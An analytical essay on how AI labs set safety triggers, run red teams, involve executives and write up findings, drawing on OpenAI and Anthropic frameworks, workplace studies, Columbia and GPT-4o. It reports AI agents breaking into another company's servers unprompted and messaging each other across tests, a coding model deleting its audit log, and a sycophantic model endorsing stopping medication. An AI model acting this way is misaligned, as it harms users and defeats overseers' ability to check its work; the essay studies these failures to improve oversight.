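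His description seems fair, and the change matters most when a result is unclear. In 2025 an unclear result led to stricter safeguards by default. Under the new policy it is more likely to lead to a discussion in a report, which the chief executive then judges adequate or not. Anthropic deserves some credit for making the change before it had reached the higher levels, when a company can still think about a rule without a particular launch in mind. But the pressure had already begun, as two weeks earlier Anthropic had said it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached one of its AI research thresholds.

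### What stopped OpenAI's training

OpenAI's slowdown in the summer of 2026 seems a less clear case of a trigger working than it first appears, because press reports describe two different stoppages and suggest different causes. Axios reported on August 7 that the company would slow development of Astra until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. Fortune (2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face.

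| What OpenAI stopped | When | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs of its strongest models that could execute code or reach the internet | Immediately after the Hugging Face incident | The incident |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, on dates it has not given | Disputed |
| Work on Astra that fell short of new security requirements | From August 7 | Test results |
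| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 | Both |

The second row is what people usually call "the pause". When OpenAI announced it on August 18, the company mentioned both the incident and the evidence about Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI stressed that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote that it had paused this training "after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident in order to harden our training infrastructure", and did not give the test results as a reason.

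The dates also suggest that the incident led to the pause. OpenAI described the two-week pause in the past tense on August 18. If it was over by then, it had begun by August 4. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) dates the conclusion that Astra might be Critical to the night of August 6. Early scores could have worried people before then, but the company had not yet made the finding that triggers action under its framework. So the pause in training probably followed from a public incident, and the restrictions on Astra followed from a test. OpenAI also says that since its finding about Astra, it has required monitoring whenever the model uses tools, not only in training and evaluations.

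Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Sam Altman as explaining that OpenAI had always said it would act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". That condition is more a judgement than a trigger. The article also reports that Anthropic did not think it had to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report.

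Even for Astra, OpenAI never fully carried out the required action. The framework calls for a halt to further development, but some Astra training continued throughout August under the new controls. OpenAI can answer that, at that point, it had only failed to rule out the Critical level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company confirmed the level on September 1, in the same post in which it judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release, and released the model two days later. On a generous reading, the early warning worked and the safeguards were ready in time. A sceptic would point out that a company that decides when a threshold has officially been reached can delay that decision until it has met the requirements.

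### Had OpenAI already crossed its own red line?

Several critics thought the framework should have stopped OpenAI earlier. A Fortune article of July 25, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has already passed its red lines* (Nolan, 2026), quotes three of them. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said it looked "awfully like" the unreleased model had met the definition of Critical. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the definition supported the same conclusion, because the models had worked on their own for a weekend, trying different attacks and combining several unknown flaws. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this did not count, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

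OpenAI did not answer Fortune's question about whether the models were Critical. It had said it would take the case to its Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee after completing its review. Its best evidence that the models were not Critical was its published safety document for GPT-5.6, the family that includes one of the two models involved. OpenAI reported that, in tests, the family's strongest models could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but could not work autonomously from end to end. OpenAI could also argue from the wording of the threshold that the models did not meet it. Johnson conceded that a model must find flaws "of all severity levels", and that the flaws used against Hugging Face might not have been severe enough.

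That defence is reasonable for GPT-5.6 Sol, which played the smaller part, but weaker for the research model that did most of the damage. The second half of the definition does not mention severity. It covers a model that can devise and carry out a new attack on a well-defended target from a broad goal, and agents had broken into another company's servers without anyone telling them to. OpenAI could still argue that Hugging Face was not well enough defended, or that the attack took many agents pooling their work. But the framework requires testers to measure what a model can do with the best available tools and set-up, so the pooling should not count in OpenAI's favour.

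The public evidence does not settle whether the research model was Critical, but it suggests that OpenAI could not have ruled this out. Two weeks later, OpenAI treated being unable to rule it out as enough to classify Astra as Critical, yet it calls Astra the first model it has placed at that level. The label would have made little difference to the research model, which OpenAI had stopped using anyway, but it would have shown that either a break-in or a test score can set off the company's trigger.

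### How triggers fail

Vague wording caused much of that dispute, and it had caused another in February, when GPT-5.3-Codex became OpenAI's first model to reach High, the level below Critical, in cyber capability. Critics told Fortune that this required OpenAI to add protections against the model itself misbehaving during large-scale internal use. OpenAI replied that the protections were necessary only if the model could also act independently over long periods, and that the model had not shown this ability. The framework mentions long-range autonomy in its description of the risk but not as a condition in its list of required safeguards, so each side could cite a passage that supported it.

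Anthropic had a similar problem with a threshold about AI compressing two years of progress into one. Readers could take this to mean that AI capabilities were improving twice as fast, or merely that researchers were twice as productive. Anthropic settled on the first meaning in April 2026. A company can easily catch such problems by giving the draft rule and a few invented test results to people who did not write the rule, and checking whether they agree about what the company must do. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the 2025 version for a related problem, which is that the sections on safeguards don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

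A company can also rewrite a threshold when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic's 2025 footnote may be one example. Another may be its 2024 decision to extend its evaluation deadline from three months to six, after it had completed some evaluations three days late. Anthropic explained that the extra days had produced better tests and that a longer interval would avoid rushed work. This may well be true, but executives under pressure can nearly always find a respectable reason to loosen a rule. A company could agree that once testing of a model has begun, any change that loosens a trigger applies only to the next model. Anthropic already publishes a log of its changes, so outsiders can compare the dates of those changes with its launch dates.

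The third way to defeat a trigger is to choose tests that the model will pass. Some testers interviewed by Ren and colleagues worked from lists of banned words. One expert, invited to test a government chatbot, received four to five thousand terms and wrote prompts to see whether the system would repeat them. A model can pass that test and still give dangerous advice in polite language. The same expert recalled a manager telling testers to skip attacks already documented online, on the assumption that engineers had fixed them. An engineer at an online shop described the attitude behind this kind of testing as aiming to be the second least compliant company in the industry rather than the least.

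Ren and colleagues also found that defenders who know the categories of attack in advance tend to strengthen the system against only those. So the testers should agree with the executive on what kind of failure counts, how many runs there will be and what each result will trigger, but keep some of the test cases to themselves. Someone who is not responsible for the launch date should choose the withheld cases.

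### Why keep some discretion

Anthropic's late evaluations also show how a rigid rule can backfire. Strictly meeting the three-month deadline would have left less time to draw out what the model could do, increasing the risk of underestimating it. In the same round, Anthropic replaced some placeholder tasks in its policy with tests it considered better, although one reading of the policy would have required a formal amendment first. It concluded that its policy needed more flexibility. A strict rule about tests may keep a company using old ones after its models have become too capable for them.

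Triggers also cover only what someone anticipated. OpenAI's framework did not cover agents in separate tests leaving each other messages, and if the break-in did lead to the two-week pause, people used their own judgement to stop the training before any threshold required it. Anthropic now states in its policy that it may pause whenever it sees fit, even if no rule requires it.

These are good reasons to let people act more strictly than the trigger requires and to let them improve a test before they know its result, but weaker reasons to let an executive relax the required action afterwards. The simplest arrangement is to choose a safe default for unclear results and make any departure from it visible. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its most severe monitoring alerts, for example, teams that are still unsure when the time runs out should pause the activity. Fortune (2026) describes the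 pause as automatic, though OpenAI says it is still working towards fully automatic shutdown.

OpenAI's framework also sets conditions for loosening a rule openly. OpenAI may lower its own requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. A company could set similar conditions for an executive who wants to set aside a trigger for a single launch, but it would still have to decide who may approve the exception.

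## Getting executives to take part in the testing

An executive who helps to set a trigger has already taken a small part in the testing. A company could go further and have the executive work with the red team, on the theory that people stand by conclusions they helped to reach. Experiments, some of them eighty years old, show that taking part can change what people do, though the reason is less clear. Most of them also studied people whom someone in authority wanted to persuade, so the results may not apply to executives, who hold the authority in an AI company.

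### Offal, bread and pyjamas

In *Forces Behind Food Habits and Methods of Change*, the psychologist Kurt Lewin compared two ways of getting women in Iowa to serve kidneys, brains and hearts at home during the Second World War. His team used six Red Cross nursing classes of about 14 women each. Three classes heard a half-hour lecture with charts, recipes and the lecturer's own cooking tips. The other three spent about as long discussing the problem with a group leader, who drew out their objections and brought in a nutritionist to answer them. At the end, each woman decided whether to try one of the meats in the coming week.

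A week later, interviewers visited the women at home. Of the 44 who had discussed and decided, 52% had served at least one of the meats, compared with 10% of the 41 who had heard the lecture. For meats that a woman had never served before, the figures were 32% and 3%.

These differences are big, but women in the same class influenced each other, so the experiment is closer to three matched pairs of classes than to 85 separate people. If the method made no difference, the discussion classes would still come out ahead in all three pairs one time in eight. Lewin also relied on what the women told the interviewers.

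The lecture covered the same facts in more detail, so better information does not explain the result. But the women in the discussion classes also talked about how to judge whether they had carried out their decisions, and Lewin mentions nothing like this in the lectures. Some of them may have served kidneys because they expected somebody to ask whether they had. In 1955 Edith Bennett tested the parts of the method separately by asking students to volunteer for psychology experiments. Discussion alone worked no better than a lecture, and committing in public worked no better than deciding in private. Asking students for a decision did help, and so did their belief that most of the group had decided the same way.

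Lewin's team also ran an experiment on bread that shows how a group decision can backfire. Four student dormitories voted on how much wholewheat bread to eat for a week, and the researchers asked four similar dormitories to eat the same amounts. In three of the dormitories that voted, 78% of the students liked the proposal, compared with 48% of those who were asked. The fourth voted to eat only wholewheat, by a small majority after a bitter argument, and only 24% of its students liked the idea. An executive who is outvoted in a meeting about test design may likewise end up more hostile to the result than one who just received it.

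Students in the dormitories that got a request were keener to succeed if they already liked wholewheat, but personal taste made no difference in the three dormitories that had voted without conflict. This gives reason to hope that an executive will set aside a preference for shipping, although the students had little to lose by eating the bread.

In the most famous experiment, in 1947, Lester Coch and John French changed how four groups of workers at a Virginia pyjama factory did their jobs and set new piece rates. They told 18 pressers about the changes and let them ask questions. A group of 13 folders chose representatives to help design the new jobs and rates, and everyone in two smaller groups took part directly. The more say the workers had, the faster they reached the new production targets. Three of the pressers quit within 40 days and others filed grievances. The pressers' output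 fell to about two-thirds of its old level for a month, according to a business blog, Learn2Reinvent's *What One Pajama Factory Story Can Teach Us About Resistance to Change* (2019).

*Democracy and worker representation in the management of change* (Desmond and Wilson, 2018) gives several reasons to distrust the comparison, including that the pressers were already known for holding down production and turning on a colleague who made too much. Coch and French could partly answer this, because they later gave 13 of the same pressers another new job and a full say in it, and the pressers quickly reached the target. But by then the company had scattered the group around the factory, and some members had left.

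The groups also heard different explanations. To show the workers who took part why costs had to fall, the managers held up two garments and said that one had sold for twice as much in 1946 as the other did in 1947. The pressers heard only that competition made the change necessary. Desmond and Wilson doubt that the garments gave a fair picture, since overall consumer prices rose by 17% between June 1946 and March 1947. If they are right, the workers helped to design jobs around a misleading premise, and taking part made them more willing to accept it. A red team could similarly mislead an executive who takes part in testing by demonstrating a minor flaw in a dramatic way.

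Later attempts were less successful. French had already tried to repeat an earlier success at the factory and got "very different" results, which he blamed on his inexperience in leading groups. In 1960 he, Joachim Israel and Dagfinn Ås reported on a Norwegian shoe factory where workers who took part in decisions produced no more than those who did not. Some of the participants' attitudes improved, mostly among those who thought it proper for workers to have a say.

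### Taking part or getting a proper explanation

By the 1980s the psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had each run experiments on whether people try harder to reach a goal they helped to set. Latham found that helping to set the goal made little difference, while Erez found that it mattered. *It was science at its best*, a retrospective from SIOP, a society of workplace psychologists, describes how the two agreed to design new experiments together, with Edwin Locke as mediator.

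Erez and Latham published joint results in 1988 that traced much of their dispute to how each had treated people who had no say in setting the goal. Erez had told them the goal curtly, while Latham had explained why it was reasonable. People given an explanation did about as well as those who had helped set the goal.

If an executive ignores a one-line finding but acts on it after an afternoon with the red team, the lab has reason to doubt that taking part in the testing made the difference. The executive may have acted because somebody finally explained the finding, and a 20-minute conversation might have had the same effect.

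In 1994, John Wagner pooled the wider research on participation at work and also found gains in performance and satisfaction so small that he questioned the practical value of participation. He and Richard Gooding had earlier found that the strongest results tended to come from studies in which the same people rated both how much say they had and how well things were going, perhaps because people who are happy at work give high marks to both.

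An executive who joins a test might change position for several reasons, and a lab should care which one applies. The best reason is that the executive learned something first-hand that a written finding leaves out. A sense of ownership is less reliable, because an executive who spends an hour attacking a model and finds nothing may become committed to believing the model is safe.

Fair treatment probably explains more about factory workers than about executives, who seldom feel powerless in front of their own red team. But an executive who first hears of a test when its result threatens a launch could reasonably feel ambushed, and asking for the executive's views beforehand would prevent that. Executives can become committed without any contact with the model. Signing a trigger puts their decision on the record, which resembles what participants did in Lewin's discussion classes. The agreement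 made before a test can therefore provide fair treatment and commitment, and a well-explained finding can provide much of the information. Time with the testers is worthwhile mainly when it would teach the executive something that an explanation would not.

### Senior managers on hospital wards

A closer parallel to an AI company is a hospital programme in which senior managers went to see safety problems for themselves. In *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around*, Tucker and Singer (2013) randomly selected 92 American hospitals, then randomly chose 24 of them to run the programme for 18 months from January 2005, and 20 finished it.

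In each round, up to four senior managers, such as the chief executive and the head of nursing, spent 30 minutes to two hours watching work in the same part of the hospital. Some also held a meeting where staff could raise safety concerns. The managers then met with local staff to go through the problems, decide what to do and assign the work. A round took about three months.

Tucker and Singer surveyed nurses before and after the programme on whether safety and quality were improving. On a five-point scale, the average score in the areas that ran the programme fell from 3.78 to 3.69, while it stayed at about 3.8 in the comparison hospitals. They had expected the programme to raise the score, but after adjusting for differences such as hospital size, they found that it had lowered it slightly, by 0.17 points.

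Managers visited 91 per cent of the areas, so absence alone does not explain the harm. The average area identified 19 problems and acted on 11. Tucker and Singer suspect that the harm came from asking staff for their concerns and then not doing enough about them. In one emergency department, they watched a manager use a whole meeting to collect opinions on which problems mattered most, leaving no time to discuss solutions. The department solved none of its problems, and its score fell from 4.4 to 3.0.

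A surgical ward in another hospital had a medication room too small for two nurses to work in at once. The hospital's chief operating officer called this "a little thing", but said it looked different "when you actually see them doing the process". The ward moved the room, and the ward's score rose from 3.6 to 4.7. Advocates of executive participation hope for results like this, but this is one ward, picked afterwards because its score had risen so much.

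Scores rose more in areas that gave senior managers responsibility for a larger share of the problems. Tucker and Singer write that increasing this share by 23 percentage points went with a gain of 0.79 points, but this appears to be a slip. In their model, 0.79 is the gain from giving senior managers all of the problems instead of none, so an increase of 23 percentage points would bring

0.23 × 0.79 ≈ 0.18 points.

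That would roughly cancel the programme's average harm. But nobody assigned this responsibility at random, and managers who volunteer for it may run better hospitals anyway.

Areas also did better if more of the problems they solved were easy. At an AI lab, fixing a broken reporting form may show testers that somebody is listening, but it does not make up for leaving a dangerous flaw in the model. The study had little chance of detecting a benefit from solving the most serious problems, because the areas with ranked problems solved an average of 88% of the top quarter.

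The trial measured nurses' opinions of their workplace because the hospitals would not share their accident records. Nurses who have just listed 19 hazards might rate their workplace lower even if it is no more dangerous than before. The trial also did not measure whether managers made better decisions, which an AI company would most want to know. Still, it is the best evidence here on what happens when senior people visit the staff who find problems, and it gives a lab good reason not to assume that visits are harmless.

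An earlier study that Tucker and Singer cite found that such visits improved views only among staff who had taken part. If the same holds for executives, sending the head of research to the red team will do little to persuade the chief executive. A lab should invite the person who will make the decision.

### Playing through a crisis

A rehearsal can give executives some experience of a disaster before one happens. Organisers describe a developing crisis, the players decide what to do, and the organisers tell them what happens next. Perla and McGrady (2011), in *Why Wargaming Works*, argue that such games change people more deeply than reading does. A reader can move past a frightening passage without doing anything, but a player has to act on the same information, defend the choice to colleagues and live with the results for the rest of the game. Perla and McGrady think this makes the story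 feel more like the player's own experience, and that some of that feeling remains after the game ends.

That is plausible, but they cite no test that compares people who play a game with people who read about the same events. Both work on games for a living, and much of their evidence is about reading. They say the novel *The Cobra Event* alarmed President Clinton about biological terrorism more than official sources had. The White House also ran a wargame on the subject at about the same time, in March 1998, and Clinton later asked Congress for another $294 million for counterterrorism. The story suggests that a vivid narrative can persuade more than a dry report, but not that a game can persuade more than a novel. They also describe an experiment, which they admit "doesn't prove much", in which students took longer to confirm that George Washington was the first president after reading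 a suspenseful account of his election.

Perla and McGrady credit the US Navy's games of the 1920s and 1930s with helping to train the commanders who won the war in the Pacific. But they acknowledge that a game the federal emergency agency played in July 2004 did not seem to help it respond to Hurricane Katrina the following year. Rosen and Kerr (2024), in *Wargaming Preferences*, found that students at the US Naval War College valued wargames as a way to learn, and that playing one made them want more. This does not settle whether wargames change later decisions, since people can enjoy an exercise and still decide as they would have before.

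A game can also persuade people of something false. In June 2001, former governors, health officials and others played Dark Winter, a game about a smallpox attack, with former senator Sam Nunn playing the president. The designers assumed that each infected person would infect ten more, which Perla and McGrady consider far too many. Nunn later told Congress about the players' "simulated shock, stress, and horror", but their distress was not evidence that the number was right. If testers design a rehearsal for executives, somebody outside the red team should check its assumptions about what the model can do.

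Designers can also make a game too comfortable by leaving out embarrassing mistakes, which Perla and McGrady call the "sanitary fantasy". The designers of a rehearsal at OpenAI in June 2026 might well have assumed that the company's monitors were running on every cybersecurity evaluation, but they were not. In a more useful script, the monitor would be off, the on-call engineer would mistake the alert for normal test behaviour, and two people would each think the other had authority to stop the run.

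Such a rehearsal could be worthwhile even if Perla and McGrady are wrong about persuasion. If nobody in the room knows who may stop the run, the company has found a gap it can close that afternoon, whether or not the players feel any differently about AI risk.

### What a lab could ask of an executive

The costs in this table are rough guesses for a large AI company.

| What the executive does | Cost | Best evidence | Main weakness of the evidence |
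|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks the model for an hour | An hour, plus perhaps a day for testers to prepare | Ward visits, which did slight harm on average | Measured nurses' opinions, not managers' decisions |
| Helps choose the questions | Two or three hours before testing | Lewin's food studies and the pyjama factory | Later studies found small effects or none |
| Joins a rehearsal of a crisis | Half a day for several executives, and weeks of design | Perla and McGrady's argument and examples | No comparison of players with readers |
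| Attends the debrief | An hour or two after each round of tests | Debriefs in the hospital programme | The trial did not test them separately |

Helping to choose the test questions looks like the best way for executives to start. It takes little effort, happens before they know the result, and leads into agreeing on a trigger. A useful question to ask an executive is "What would you need to see before you would delay this launch?" One might care whether the model behaves badly under ordinary customer instructions, while another might want to know whether it can do so without leaving a trace. If the red team tests for those things, the executive will find it harder to call the result irrelevant. The nearest precedent is the pyjama workers who helped design their jobs, though an executive can walk away from a test more easily than they could leave jobs they needed.

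The debrief comes next, if the executive can assign people and money there. If the executive can only listen, it becomes another presentation. The organisers should keep the ranking of problems short, or do it beforehand, to avoid repeating what happened in the emergency department's meeting.

An hour at the keyboard is most useful when the executive doubts a particular finding. For example, the coding model deleted the audit log in 4 of 50 runs. An executive who thinks that test was contrived can rewrite the instructions as a customer would and have the testers run the model again. If the deletions continue, the objection is much weaker, but if they stop, the executive may have found a real limit to the finding, which the testers should want to know about. A general tour of the model's worst behaviour that doesn't address a specific question is more like the hospital visits, and less worthwhile.

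Rehearsals cost the most, and the evidence that they persuade anyone is the weakest. A company should probably run a rehearsal to test its emergency procedures, and treat any change in its executives' attitudes as a bonus.

### When taking part does harm

An hour with a model gives a poor idea of how often it fails. Suppose each run of the coding task takes ten minutes, so the executive watches six runs. If the model deletes the log in 8% of runs, the chance of seeing no deletions at all is

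0.92⁶ ≈ 0.61.

About three in five executives would leave without seeing the model fail. An executive who saw one deletion would have seen the model fail in at least a sixth of its runs, twice the true rate. If testers avoid this problem by showing only their most effective attack, they create the opposite one, because executives then see the model fail every time.

The testers can show one of the four failures, chosen at random, beside a few of the 46 runs without a failure, and keep the total of 4 in 50 on the screen throughout. The executive's own six runs should not count towards the trigger or outweigh the original 50, but the red team can properly test any question that comes up in them.

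Executives can also interfere, sometimes without meaning to. Testers may avoid an embarrassing line of attack when the person who decides their budget is in the room. Interviews by Ren and colleagues found that some managers pressed red teams to go easy on the product. An executive who helps design a test also gains a new reason to dismiss it, which is that the testers did not ask quite the right question. A written record of the agreed questions deals with most such complaints. The executive should choose what the test is about, and the testers should choose the attacks and judge the results without the executive present.

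The hospital trial points to another danger, that executives may ask about problems that then go unfixed. In one hospital where a committee had to approve problems before anyone could fix them, the safety officer said the visits made staff more aware of the problems, which became "a bone of contention" if nobody resolved them. Singer said in Relias Media's *Popularity of safety walks surges* that hospitals unwilling to commit fully should do something else, because asking about problems and then ignoring them creates a "negative spiral". Similarly, a red team that spends a day preparing for the chief executive and then watches the model ship unchanged may put less effort into the next finding.

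*‘Management by Walking Around’ programs in hospitals may do more harm*, from the Harvard School of Public Health, reports the researchers' advice to act on known problems before generating large numbers of new reports. For an AI company with a long list of unrepaired findings, this probably means spending the executive's hour on that list. The executive could pick one serious finding that has waited for months, watch a tester reproduce it, and, before leaving the room, assign someone to repair it.

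## Writing and handing over the finding

An executive may join the red team for an afternoon but will learn about most findings from a document or briefing. Writing these is harder than it sounds because some of what testers learn is *tacit*, meaning they have never had to put it into words. For example, they may sense that a reply is odd before they can say why.

### Why companies fail to learn from themselves

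In *Exploring Internal Stickiness*, Szulanski (1996) studied why companies find it hard to copy a successful method from one of their own units to another. He examined 122 such transfers at eight companies, including Chevron, Kaiser Permanente and Rank Xerox. The transfers covered 38 practices, from software development procedures to methods for calculating costs. For each transfer, he sent questionnaires to the unit that had the method, the unit that was supposed to adopt it and a third party, and he received 271 responses.

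Managers usually blamed failed transfers on jealousy, turf wars or a dislike of other people's ideas. Szulanski gave each of nine possible barriers a weight according to how closely it tracked trouble with the transfer, after allowing for the other eight. The three heaviest had little to do with motivation:

- The receiving unit lacked the background to see the value of the method and apply it (0.53).
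- Nobody fully understood why the method worked (0.34).
- The two units had a distant or difficult relationship (0.33).

The receiving unit's lack of motivation had a weight of 0.18, and the other unit's only 0.05.

All three barriers have counterparts in an AI company. An executive who has never used a coding agent may not see why a missing audit log matters. The testers may not know why the model deletes the log, so they can't predict when it will do so again. If the tester and the executive have never spoken, neither is likely to call the other to clear up confusion.

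Szulanski's main analysis could use only 87 of the questionnaires, though the same three barriers came first when he dropped one measure and could use 142. His sample is a more serious problem for anyone applying the study to safety findings. He chose companies with strong reasons to share their methods, and he had trouble finding abandoned transfers. Motivation may have mattered little because nearly everyone in the sample was motivated. An executive who accepts a safety finding may have to give up a launch date, whereas a unit benefits from adopting a better way of working out its costs.

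### Words, meanings and interests

Carlile, in *Transferring, Translating and Transforming*, leaves more room for that kind of conflict. He describes three boundaries between groups of specialists, each harder to cross than the one before. *Knowledge boundaries and transactive memory system development in cross functional teams* explains them as differences in vocabulary, interpretation and interests. Carlile illustrates them with the development of an engineering tool at a car company. The example shows that the categories are useful but doesn't test them.

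The finding that the coding model deleted its audit log in 4 of 50 runs could run into all three. If the executive doesn't know what an audit log is, the tester can define it. Ariadne's *Limits to Information Transfer* gives a shared language as the remedy at this level.

Suppose the executive knows the words but takes 8% as an ordinary bug rate for unfinished software, while the tester takes it to mean that the model sometimes destroys the record of what it did. The tester then has to translate, for instance by explaining that a customer who gives the model 100 similar jobs a day could lose about eight logs a day and have no way to check what happened in those jobs.

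After that, the two may understand each other perfectly and still disagree, because only the executive has promised to launch on Thursday. Rewriting the report won't resolve that. Carlile calls the necessary step *transformation*, which here means that somebody has to change a plan. The company could launch without letting the model delete files, postpone the launch, or hold the executive responsible for lost logs as well as late releases. A clear report still helps a little, because it stops people from passing off a conflict of interests as a misunderstanding.

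### The foam that hit Columbia

On January 16, 2003, about 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off, a piece of insulating foam broke away from its fuel tank and made a hole in the heat-resistant panels along the front edge of the left wing. As Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on February 1, hot air entered through the hole and melted the wing from inside. The shuttle broke up, and all seven crew members died.

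NASA engineers had spotted the strike on film the day after launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes three requests that they and their colleagues at a contractor then made for military photographs of the wing. Rodney Rocha, co-chair of the team assessing the damage, made the third on January 21 in an email to managers in his own engineering department.

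Rocha's email was in many ways well written. He explained that without better pictures the team's answers might range from acceptable to "horrible", and he listed some things NASA could still do if the wing was damaged. But he gave no deadline and did not say what should happen if nobody answered. He also sent the request through the engineering department instead of the managers running the flight, which made it look like something engineers would find interesting rather than something the mission needed.

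The next morning Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for photographs. None of them did, and NASA withdrew its request to the military within 90 minutes of making it. Ham has said she did not know that the damage team wanted the photographs, and the board points out that she never asked the team.

The engineers then heard that they would have to show a "mandatory need". When the board later asked them what this meant, most shrugged. They wanted the photographs to find out whether the wing was dangerously damaged, and they could not prove the need was mandatory until they knew. They now had to show that the flight was unsafe, although NASA normally required its engineers to show that a flight was safe.

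Their doubts shrank further when they reported their analysis on January 24. They had estimated the damage with Crater, a mathematical model that engineers had checked against debris of up to 3 cubic inches. The foam was about 1,200 cubic inches, or 400 times as large, although the team thought at the time that it might be 640 times as large.

| Step | What remained of the concern |
|---|---|
| Crater's first result | Damage deeper than the wing's protective tiles are thick |
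| The engineers' judgement | The foam probably did not get through, but the team is unsure where it hit and how far to trust Crater |
| Their slides, 7 a.m. | A title about how cautious the model is, with the difference in size at the bottom |
| A manager's spoken summary, 8 a.m. | No sign of a burn-through, though "a lot of uncertainty" |
| Ham's restatement | Some repairs after landing |
| The official minutes | Nothing about the foam |

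Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information, counted five uses of "significant" or "significantly" on one of the slides. In one place the word meant something like "detectable", and in another it meant enough damage to kill everyone on board. To the engineers, the conclusion that there was no "safety-of-flight issue" meant that a limited analysis had not found a danger, but several of them believed the managers took it to mean that the analysis had ruled one out.

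The engineers had wrongly persuaded themselves that Columbia could land safely, and their briefing dealt mostly with the tiles, not the front-edge panels that had broken. Ham needed to know how unreliable their conclusion was, because an accurate summary of the conclusion alone would have reassured her just as much.

Better slides might not have been enough. On January 22, Ham had asked whether managers could say that foam from the tank would never do dangerous damage. One of them, Lambert Austin, replied "NO" and named the front-edge panels among the vulnerable areas. The board concluded that the senior managers understood the danger in principle but did little to follow it up. Ham was also responsible for preparing the next launch, due in about a month, and most of her questions about the foam concerned whether it would delay that flight. The problem looks more like Carlile's third boundary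 than his first two.

### The update that felt slightly off

OpenAI had a much smaller failure of this kind in 2025. On April 24 and 25, it released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. Users reported that it supported a decision to stop taking medication and told one person that they were a messenger from God, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025).

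By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, and the restoration took about a day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that came before the release. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talk to each new model to get a sense of how it behaves, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some of these testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI considered whether to hold back an update with good results because of these impressions alone, and decided to launch it, which it now calls "the wrong call". Willison (2025), in a blog post of the same title, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the test results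 over the testers' impressions.

The user test was weaker evidence than it looked. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, and OpenAI uses the same kind of rating to judge its user tests. A model trained to get good ratings will tend to do well on such a test, whether or not it gives good advice.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that one update in ten has a serious fault like this one, so the odds that a new update is faulty are 1 to 9. Suppose also that testers feel uneasy about 80% of faulty updates and 20% of sound ones. Once they say that an update feels off, the odds become

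(1/9) × (0.8/0.2) = 4/9,

which is a 31% chance of a fault. Now the users say that they like it. If people like flattering updates as often as sound ones, this adds no information and the chance stays at 31%. But an executive who assumes that users are five times as likely to approve of a sound update will divide the odds by five, and arrive at a chance of only 8%. Whether to launch therefore depends a good deal on whether a flattering model could fail the user test, and the testers' vague remark gave nobody a reason to ask.

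The testers share some of the responsibility for this. OpenAI staff had been discussing sycophancy for a while, but none of the testers explicitly named it as the problem, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI has not said who approved the release, and Georgetown Law listed that among its open questions. The people who decided gave favourable numbers more weight than a qualitative warning, but it is unclear whether they had taken part in the testing.

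OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch checks, to give its testers' impressions more weight, and to let some users try updates early and comment on them. It also said it would treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the user tests looked good. In July 2025 Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged for anyone independent to check them.

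### A format for a finding

These two cases suggest eight things a written finding should contain. The table fills them in for the coding model from the earlier example, which was due for release on a Thursday.

| Part of the finding | What the testers write | The coding model |
|---|---|---|
| What we saw | The behaviour in plain words, with a full transcript attached | When we told the model to make a broken program pass its tests, it sometimes deleted the audit log |
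| How often | Failures and total attempts, or "not counted" | 4 of 50 runs |
| How sure we are | A rough probability or range, and the main reason for doubt | We are certain that it happens. The true rate is probably between 2% and 19%, but we tried only one kind of task |
| Who is exposed | The people who could suffer, and how | Customers who let the model delete files and rely on the log to check its work |
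| What would prove us wrong | A result that would make the testers withdraw the finding | No deletions in 59 runs with instructions that customers wrote |
| Decision needed | The smallest step that would deal with the risk | Stop the model from deleting files, or delay the release |
| By when | A date and time while the decision can still make a difference | Noon on Wednesday |
| If nobody replies | What will happen by default | The model goes out on Thursday without permission to delete files |

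No one has tested this format. The argument for it is that it might have prevented some past failures. Most of its parts are self-explanatory, but a few are easy to get wrong.

The testers should put their main doubt in the same sentence as their conclusion. The Columbia team could have written, "We see no burn-through, but our model has only been tested on debris less than a hundredth of this size." A busy manager might still have shortened that sentence, but would have had to remove the warning deliberately.

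Saying what would prove the finding wrong gives a sceptical executive a specific test to ask for. It also makes the testers think about how they could be mistaken.

Good writing can ease a conflict of interests only through the choice of what to ask the executive to decide. An executive who would fight a month's delay may readily agree to remove one permission. The request should still be enough to deal with the danger, but testers often ask for more than they need, or describe the problem without saying what they want the executive to do.

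The executive has to agree to the last line before the test, as with a trigger. Without that agreement, the honest entry is "the model will launch with this problem". That is still worth writing down, because the executive will then know what will happen if they don't respond.

### The GPT-4o warning, rewritten

This version of the GPT-4o warning, including every number in it, is invented. It assumes the testers who felt uneasy had spent another hour or two working out why.

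| Part of the finding | Invented warning, Tuesday, April 22, 2025 |
|---|---|
| What we saw | The update agrees with users more than the current model does. It praised a plan to quit a job that day with no savings |
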